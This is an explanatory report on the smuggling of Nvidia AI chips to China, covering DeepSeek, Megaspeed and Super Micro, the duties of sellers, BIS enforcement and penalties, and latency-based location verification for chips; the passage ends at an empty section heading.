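The best-known alleged user of smuggled chips is DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips. The chips had supposedly first gone to data centres in other countries, where people dismantled the equipment and took it to China. Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

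Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek did have Blackwell chips and that they were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", a region of northern China. The official also expected DeepSeek to "remove the technical indicators" that could reveal which chips it had used. In April, Bloomberg reported that the company was hiring engineers for the same data centre. The House Select Committee on China cited all three reports but added no evidence of its own.

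DeepSeek does not seem to have removed every indicator of which chips it used. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Will DePue, Unemployment Labs, November 2026) finds traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of both versions of DeepSeek's V4 model.

Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers. A chip generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that matched those traces.

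With that many attempts, some matches will occur by chance, and the best of these should reach about 8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. The best match for each of the six suspected Blackwell models reached at least 49 sigma. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it gave the right answer every time. He reproduced the match for the smaller V4 model on a Blackwell chip.

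This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that it trained the whole model on them, because the traces show only where the model started. It does not show that anyone smuggled the chips, since DeepSeek could have legally rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, and those would leave the same traces as chips in Inner Mongolia. The claim about Inner Mongolia still depends on the unnamed official. DePue's estimate that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips fits The Information's report of "several thousand".

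DePue found the same kind of traces in recent models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest models he could examine from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu instead matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips. That does not show that these three companies complied with the rules, because Hopper includes both the restricted H100 and the H800, which Nvidia sold legally in China until October 2023.

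DePue estimates that the final training runs for five of the Blackwell models needed about 500 to 3,000 chips each. Together, these runs would have needed fewer than 10,000 chips, with less than 4 percent of the processing power in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Companies need many more chips for experiments and serving customers. Even so, a smuggling ring that accounts for a small share of the national total could supply enough chips to train a leading model.

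### Other companies, universities and the military

Some buyers are not AI developers. A broker who called himself William told The Information that he had arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to Grunewald and Fist, the broker helped the customer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre there in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips later went to China. The customer paid about $50,000 a chip, roughly twice what Hsu paid Lenovo.

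Loan documents provide better evidence because they identify some of the Blackwell equipment at the Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Shanghai Shuoyao offered a lender equipment including a GB300 cabinet, with 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The filings gave a serial number. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a finance firm owned by a local government agency.

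Both companies may rent the chips out, so the final users are still unknown. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the cabinet to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Universities are the best-documented users, though they buy few chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in just over six months. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some universities under US restrictions have also bought Nvidia chips.

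C4ADS found only indirect links to the armed forces. Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship design institute that ultimately belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. The university sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for a stated civilian purpose, controlling a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. Peking University, whose health centre bought restricted networking equipment for a medical AI system, also has indirect defence ties.

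C4ADS was more worried about a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, which specialises in the study and education of ethnic minorities. The Chinese government has used facial recognition to monitor minorities, but this contract was for "smart" classrooms. C4ADS does not say which chip the server contained. None of these contracts shows a military unit or a police force using a smuggled AI chip.

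Military users may still exist without appearing in public records, since an army is unlikely to publish its contracts for smuggled equipment. Grunewald and Fist point out that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly prevent BIS from investigating freely inside China. The public evidence is much stronger for Moolenaar's claim that Chinese AI companies want American chips than for his claim that the smugglers "sought to arm China".

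## What Nvidia and other sellers checked and knew

Nvidia and server makers originally sold nearly all the chips in the smuggling cases, apparently lawfully. Whether those sellers did anything wrong depends on what they knew about the buyers. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say insiders deceived the company's compliance staff. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is harder to judge. It obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect that some of them went to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that chips were being diverted, but in early December 2026 he told Congress that they were.

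### What a seller has to find out

A seller that needs no licence to ship servers to Malaysia still cannot legally ship them if it knows the buyer will send them on to China. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them, for example by telling its sales staff not to ask where the servers are going.

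BIS's "know your customer" guidance lists warning signs, which it calls red flags. They include a buyer with little business background, a product that doesn't suit the buyer's line of work and a freight company named as the final destination. A seller can generally take the buyer's word for who will use the goods unless there is a red flag, which the seller has to look into. A seller that still has doubts should hold the shipment or ask BIS.

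These rules mostly protect a seller whose customer lied carefully. They offer less protection if the buyer turns out to have a Chinese parent company, because the original sale then needed a licence. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company didn't know it needed a licence, although criminal charges require proof that it acted wilfully. A customer that hides its ownership can therefore cause a seller more legal trouble than one that hides its plans for the servers.

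### Who can see the end user

Nvidia sells many of its AI chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to data-centre operators, either directly or through distributors. The operators may then rent the machines out. Each company mainly knows its direct customers.

| Company | What it can normally see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its direct buyers, and the operators it approves as cloud partners | Later sales by server makers and distributors |
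| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address and the stated end user | What happens after delivery |
| Distributor | The next buyer | Who that buyer is acting for |
| Cloud operator | Where the servers are and who pays to use them | Who is behind a customer's company |

The operator is best placed to know whether servers are still in the building, but is also the company most likely to lie if they are not. Nvidia is further removed from the servers but still has considerable influence, because its chips are scarce and server makers depend on it for supply. Its partner programme also gives it a direct relationship with operators that buy their servers from other companies.

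According to McGuire, Huang told senators that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. This defence is reasonable when a buyer is several sales away and unknown to Nvidia, as in some of the smaller cases, but weaker for an operator that Nvidia has approved.

### Super Micro's audit of August 2025

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the $2.5 billion case, but prosecutors say those servers were replicas.

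At the $227,000 per server quoted in the Thai case, 2,107 servers would cost about $480 million. That is close to the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in April and May, so the auditors may have been checking that batch. If they were checking everything Company-1 had bought, even an accurate count would probably have left most of those purchases unaccounted for.

The August audit also came late, about three months after the spring servers had allegedly left. An earlier visit might have found real servers still waiting for shipment, but it could not have stopped Company-1 from sending them to China the following week.

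The storage itself was a reason to ask questions, because AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants them running. There can be innocent explanations, such as a data centre that isn't ready. But switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas within minutes, without any special technology.

If the Department of Justice is right, the auditors were deceived by a co-founder and a manager who could find out what would satisfy them. The staff look like victims, but it is less clear that the company was one, because courts can treat what a senior executive knows as the company's own knowledge.

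### Megaspeed's new owner

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on business filings, traces Megaspeed to a Singaporean company set up in 2015 and called 7Road International until March 2023. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, was its managing director for eight months that year.

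In November 2023 Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to Swiftdata, a Singaporean company only weeks old. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later, according to a *New York Times* investigation that McGuire cites. The transfer came three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Under Singaporean ownership, Megaspeed could still get advanced chips without a licence.

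Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data centre. At the end of 2023 it had $33 million in assets, including $5.7 million in cash. A year later its assets had reached $3 billion, and its annual revenue had risen from nothing to $294 million.

Swiftdata does not look like a company with billions of dollars of equipment. Its two listed officers are also Megaspeed's only listed officers. Liang (2026) found an interior design firm at the address Swiftdata had registered in April (*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

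Megaspeed says Alice Huang has had no role in the company since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). That implies she had one for almost two years after her holding company gave up ownership. Singapore's government says she downplayed her role, but Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, reportedly told a White House official that she was "not as important" as she claimed.

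This doesn't prove that Megaspeed had a secret Chinese parent, since holding companies often have few officers and no real office. But Megaspeed was a new business with very little money, and it had been sold just after a rule made its owner's nationality decisive, so a careful seller would have wanted to know who was behind Swiftdata. Four days is very little time to find out, although Nvidia may have started its review earlier and may not have known about the sale.

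Cotton (2025), a letter from Senator Tom Cotton to the commerce secretary, repeats more warning signs from an earlier *New York Times* report. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, its chief executive lived in Shanghai, and US officials had found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Cotton adds that Megaspeed accounted for almost 2 percent of an unnamed American company's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024. The company is evidently Nvidia, which should have known a lot about such a large customer even if most of the orders went through its partners.

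### Alibaba's deposits

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ because they measure different things. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found about $13.3 billion in deals for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. Customs records are a better guide to what Megaspeed received. Thairath Online reports that they show imports of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. In the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar claimed that Alice Huang's company had access to "over $12 billion" of chips, which is much closer to the contract total than to the customs figure.

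Megaspeed's main customer was Alibaba, through a Singaporean subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded two refundable deposits from Apex: $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Each deposit works out to about $3.4 million per unit.

Later that year, Megaspeed imported newer Blackwell chips at about $45,000 each. At that price, the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large cabinets would cost about $3.2 million. If Apex's modules and systems were cabinets of this kind, its deposits covered roughly the hardware's full cost, and the two deals would account for about 76,000 chips, more than half of Megaspeed's known imports.

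Renting those chips to Alibaba outside China was generally legal at the time, and operators often need a large customer's money to buy equipment. But the more of the hardware Alibaba paid for, the more Alibaba looks like the real buyer. Some of Megaspeed's purchases might have needed a licence even if the chips never left Malaysia, under BIS's broad and disputed reading of its old rule.

Reuters found no evidence in the documents that hardware reached China, and could not tell who had used the computing power. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that Alibaba called reporting on its Megaspeed ties "groundless".

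### How Aivres could buy the chips

One of Megaspeed's primary suppliers was Aivres, a server maker in California and an affiliate of Inspur, the Chinese company on the Entity List. The chips could get from Nvidia to Alibaba without anyone applying for a licence:

1. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres inside the United States. Nothing left the country, so there was no export to license, even though Aivres had a blacklisted Chinese affiliate.
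2. Aivres built the servers and shipped them to Megaspeed in Southeast Asia. This was an export, but the licence requirement depended on where the recipient's parent company was, and Megaspeed's was in Singapore on paper.
3. Megaspeed rented the servers to Alibaba's subsidiary. Before November 2026, renting computing power generally needed no licence.

If Megaspeed was genuinely Singaporean and kept the servers, all three steps were probably lawful. If it had a Chinese parent, Aivres needed a licence for the second step, and would have to explain what it knew about a customer that shared its Chinese connections.

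Nvidia did not need an investigation to learn about Aivres's background. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that one of the two companies is an Nvidia "preferred partner" and that the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. The second description fits Aivres, formerly Inspur Systems. Nvidia could argue that selling to Aivres was legal, but it could not very plausibly claim that it didn't know who Aivres was.

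### The "do not sell" list

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The main events after that were:

- May 2025: Investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales involving Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list. Commerce officials and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed.
- October 2025: The *New York Times* published its first investigation, Cotton wrote his letter, and Singapore's police said they were investigating Megaspeed.
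- November 2025: Nvidia said its checks had found the chips where they should be. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 more.
- November 2026: BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List.

*Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the dates of the records request and the ban. Their order suggests that the request prompted the ban. In about August 2026, Teter reportedly told the White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed for a different reason, bad publicity about Alice Huang. But Megaspeed came to wide attention only in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, four months after the ban. Either Teter meant less prominent publicity, or the unnamed person who described the call got the reason wrong, or the explanation was misleading.

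The ban did not cut Megaspeed off. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from Malaysian trade records that the 17,544 chips the company imported that November were GB300s, Blackwell chips worth about $787 million in total. McGuire thinks Aivres may have been the supplier. Reuters found an $804 million order for GB300 equipment involving an Inspur-linked American supplier. The values are close enough that this could be the same hardware, but Reuters could not establish which of Megaspeed's orders were fulfilled.

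Nvidia says it banned "all sales and shipments" to Megaspeed. Megaspeed bought so much through partners that the ban's effect depended on whether they stopped selling to it too. Nvidia could have warned them or reduced their supplies if they refused to stop. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, 17 months after the ban, which would have somewhat reassured a server maker that it was an acceptable customer.

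### What Nvidia's inspectors found

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, according to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. The later wording allowed for some chips being unaccounted for, and even a small percentage of 136,000 chips could be thousands.

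Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia then checked more warehouses and said they held the missing equipment, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling treats the 50,000 as chips that inspectors could not locate. In Stanciuc's account, they were missing from Nvidia's sales count, so they could have been in Malaysia all along. Either way, Nvidia's first assurance was worth little, because Nvidia could not have confirmed the location of chips it had left out of its count, and those chips made up more than a third of Megaspeed's known imports.

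Some evidence is in Nvidia's favour. The company says it asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed, and the government said no. The Commerce Department later let it send Megaspeed spare parts. Officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and could have put it on the Entity List at any time, but they waited until 23 November 2026. Moolenaar himself has asked why Commerce took so long.

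When BIS did act, it cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS can make such a finding of risk without proving that anyone has diverted a chip. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The best public evidence of diversion is the Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The *New York Times* also traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to her. But neither finding shows that the equipment came from Megaspeed's stock, and 400 servers would be a small part of what Megaspeed imported.

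### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Prosecutors now say Super Micro servers worth $510 million were going to China around that time. According to Moolenaar, Huang had also dismissed reports of smuggling as "fake news".

Huang's first session with Congress was a closed interview with House members on 1 December 2026 that lasted nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". In his opening statement, Huang maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any chips "to the best of my knowledge". Both remarks appear in a New Indian Express report reposted on VoteWiser's *John Moolenaar*. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that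 much of the time he answered that he did not know or did not recall.

Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman, accused Huang of "willful blindness", which in criminal law means believing something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Mast was giving a political opinion, but the right question to ask about Megaspeed is whether Huang was willfully blind. Poor memory and weak record-keeping would not be enough to prove that he was.

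Teter answered questions the next day. According to the Select Committee on China, Huang had said that Teter was ultimately responsible for export compliance. The committee said Teter could not answer questions about Alice Huang's alleged smuggling and often referred to subordinates. Moolenaar said the two men's accounts differed on chip diversion and other subjects. He did not explain how they differed on diversion, so it is unclear whether they contradicted each other or remembered different things.

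On 3 December Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. His remarks in Taipei are difficult to defend if that was early in the year, but he may have believed them if it was later.

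Huang disputed that Nvidia had broken the rules. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he expressed his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. But a seller can also break the law by ignoring a high probability that a customer is a smuggler. His claim also covers only Nvidia's own sales, and much of Megaspeed's hardware came from other companies.

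He had also become more careful in what he said about Megaspeed. He first said that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not diverted chips. Two days later, he wrote that he "did not believe" it was doing so and that recent press reports had raised further questions. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

Lawmakers pressed him on Alice Huang because he had had an undisclosed relationship with her, and US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims. He testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. He could have learned about Megaspeed from her, but the relationship does not show what he learned.

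Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, which could help if the people in them can stop a sale. By Huang's account, Nvidia already had a global team looking for red flags while Megaspeed was buying, so a lack of staff may not have been the main problem.

### What investigators still want to know

The Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The authorities have so far not established an export violation, according to EconoTimes.

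Singapore's police are also investigating Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board is conducting its own review. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia whatever the investigators conclude about its intentions. The inaccurate chip count and the imports after the ban support that description.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, according to Hendrix's transcript. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board members. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

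Gioino reports that a Republican senator has asked for the letters the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia. The letters may be more useful than further testimony because they could show what officials told Nvidia about Megaspeed and when. If Commerce described specific evidence of diversion before the November 2025 imports, Nvidia would struggle to argue that it had simply been deceived. If Commerce said that Nvidia could keep supplying Megaspeed, much of the responsibility would lie with the government.

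## Inspections, penalties and tracking where chips are

Super Micro's auditors apparently counted replica servers, and Nvidia gave officials a count of chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. When sellers' checks fail like this, BIS has to find out for itself where the chips went. It can send an officer to look, and it can punish violators to deter others. But it has few inspectors, and its fines rose sharply only in 2025. Some members of Congress also want chips to show roughly where they are. Tracking can prove that a chip is outside China, but a chip's failure to respond doesn't prove that it is in China.

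### Who inspects, and how often

A post-shipment verification is a visit BIS makes after goods are delivered. Its analysts use shipping records, licence records and intelligence to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. BIS rates the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A check is unverified if the officer couldn't finish it, for example because the company refused to cooperate. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the company on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start an investigation.

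The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,786 of these visits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, plus 54 checks before shipment, across 73 countries. About a dozen officers abroad did about 88 percent of this work. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A draft amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) puts the number at 11, with some officers covering several countries. Each officer averaged roughly 140 checks a year, or more than one every two working days. An officer on that schedule can confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory, but has little time to examine a warehouse holding 2,000 servers.

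BIS did 174 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one for every 10,000 of the almost 1.8 million U.S. exports there, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The ratio looks worse than it is, because most of those exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. Checks in China would also miss most smuggled chips, because their paperwork names a buyer elsewhere.

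BIS's handling of the checks it did select is more worrying. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 checks from a five-year period and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS had also not added the Chinese companies to its watch list after 13 checks with bad results. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because BIS's case-tracking system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. A month earlier, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) had described similar weaknesses in the checks meant to stop goods reaching Russia and Belarus.

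Visits in China also need the Chinese government's permission. Getting it can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors, according to a bipartisan letter quoted by the House Select Committee on China. A wait that long gives the buyer time to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) adds that chips can move again after import. Even a successful visit to a licensed H200 buyer would mainly show which chips were there that day.

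Officers need cooperation in other countries too, but the US government has more influence there. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

### Officers and money

BIS has grown since 2025. In July 2026 its head, Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials abroad (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The administration asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for the fiscal year that began in October. The request for the whole bureau, including the staff who handle licences, was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler thought the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the full request would make its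 budget only about two and a half times as big.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent figures seem to support him. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), reported that the unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution.

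A few large cases produce most of this money, however. The chip-design software maker Cadence accounted for $95 million of the year's $108 million in civil penalties, and the other 52 civil cases averaged about $250,000 each. Fines are also a poor measure of success against smugglers, because a shell company may have no money left to collect. If BIS judged its agents by the money they brought in, the agents would have good reason to concentrate on large, solvent companies.

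Some trade lawyers object, as in Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, that the request pays for agents but not for guidance to help honest exporters follow the rules. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. BIS did answer about 35,500 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, but the increase may reflect more confusion among exporters as much as more help from BIS.

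### Criminal and civil penalties

The government can punish an export violation in two ways and can use both in the same case. The maximum penalties below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*.

| | Criminal | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Justice Department | BIS |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Must the violator have acted wilfully? | Yes | No |
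| Maximum per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars the violator from taking part in American exports. That could be much worse than a fine for a manufacturer with customers around the world.

The fixed civil sum of $374,474 matters only for small shipments, because twice the transaction's value exceeds it once the transaction is worth more than about $187,000. That is less than the $227,000 price of one server in the Thai case. If a manufacturer sent $100 million worth of AI servers to a front company without the required licence, BIS could fine it up to $200 million.

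Whether that would deter the manufacturer depends on its profit and its chance of being caught. If it makes $10 million on the sale, a 5 percent chance of a $200 million fine cancels out the expected gain. The table shows this break-even chance for two levels of profit. The last column uses a fine of half the sale value, which is what the German manufacturer Bosch paid in 2026.

| Profit on a $100 million sale | Maximum fine ($200 million) | Fine at Bosch's rate ($50 million) |
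|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 20% |
| $50 million | 25% | 100% |

A very profitable seller facing fines like Bosch's would lose nothing on average by breaking the rules, even if BIS caught it every time. This leaves out legal costs, damage to its reputation, and the risk of prison sentences or losing its export privileges.

### Do the penalties deter?

The House Select Committee on China found that penalties do not deter violations. It argued that smugglers know criminal violations are hard to prove, while exporters know that civil fines have "tight statutory caps" and so don't check their customers properly. BIS officials partly agree. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". In July 2026, Kessler said that too many companies had once viewed export controls as a "cost of doing business" but that this had "changed dramatically".

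The main corporate example given by the House Select Committee on China is Cadence, which agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million to settle criminal and civil charges. It had unlawfully exported chip-design tools through front organisations to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The risk of punishment did not deter Cadence, but the case can't show that a $140 million settlement fails to deter other companies, because the settlement came after the violation.

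Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Most of the shipments in the court cases took place before this increase could have had much effect. Weak penalties may well have encouraged those shipments, but there has been little time to see whether stronger ones deter smuggling.

The settlements also raise doubts about whether the caps are the problem. BIS described its February 2026 penalty on Applied Materials, the maker of chipmaking machines, as the legal maximum. In other cases it settled for far less than it could have demanded:

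| Case | Value of the goods | Approximate civil maximum | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $300 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | about $126 million, inferred from the penalty | $252 million | $252 million |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $144 million | $36 million |
| Californian brush maker, 2026 | $400,000 | $6.7 million | $1.7 million, suspended |

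The Bosch figures come from Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (2026). Bosch had sold controlled products to Huawei. It cooperated with investigators and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Such leniency has a purpose, because companies have little reason to cooperate if they expect the maximum penalty whatever they do. The brush maker's maximum penalty was so much higher than its sales because it committed 18 violations. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that the penalty was suspended, so the company may never have to pay it.

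BIS also showed Applied Materials some leniency. The company must pay the fine and complete two audits, but BIS suspended a three-year denial of its export privileges as long as it complies, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Enforcing the denial could have hurt American chip factories that rely on the company's machines.

Raising the caps would therefore matter most in the worst cases. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would double the value-based maximum to four times the transaction's value and raise the fixed maximum to $1.2 million, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), from Rep. Self's office. Under those caps, BIS could have fined Applied Materials twice as much. They would have made no obvious difference to Bosch, whose fine was a quarter of the existing maximum.

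The chance of getting caught probably matters more to smugglers than the maximum sentence. The 20-year maximum is already severe, but prosecutors did not win their first conviction for diverting AI chips until October 2025. BIS reports that its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, but that total is a poor measure of the risk a chip smuggler faces because it includes cases involving guns bound for Mexico, stolen cars and a cocaine conspiracy involving aircraft.

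### Alperovitch's case for civil enforcement

Alperovitch told the Select Committee on China that the government relies too heavily on prosecutions, which are slow, expensive and hard to win. He would reserve them for the worst violations and build a much more active civil enforcement system. BIS could fine a company that prosecutors can't convict, take away its export privileges, remove it from government purchasing and name it publicly.

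Civil fines make the most sense for manufacturers, distributors and shipping companies. They have money and reputations to lose, and they are often the only ones able to stop a suspicious order. A large server maker that expected a fine for ignoring warning signs would probably ask harder questions before shipping to an unknown company in Bangkok. Civil cases could also move faster than the Super Micro prosecution, which will reach trial a year after the indictment at the earliest.

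Civil penalties would affect the smugglers much less. Janford Realtor had no real business to protect, and its owners could register another company if BIS banned it. The threat of prison is more useful against such people, provided the authorities can reach them.

The lower standard of proof also makes mistakes more likely. BIS could punish a seller whose customer had lied convincingly, and sellers might respond by turning away honest buyers in Southeast Asia. BIS could reduce this problem by reserving large fines for companies that ignored clear warning signs, and by telling exporters more precisely what to check. That would require some of the guidance that the trade lawyers say is missing from the budget.

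### How a chip can show where it is

Inspections and penalties both depend on someone noticing that chips have gone missing. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers help only when someone already suspects a shipment, and a smuggler who repacks the servers may find them.

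Location verification would use the chip itself. GPS is a poor fit because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The method works like this:

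1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because they have to go there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in mainland China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

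Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, the limit rises to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The smuggler also can't prepare replies in advance, because the chip has to sign a new random number each time.

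A slow reply proves much less, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a busy or indirect connection. The operator can repeat the test, keep the fastest result and put landmarks close to the main data centres, but some chips that are where they should be will still look suspicious.

### What the method cannot show

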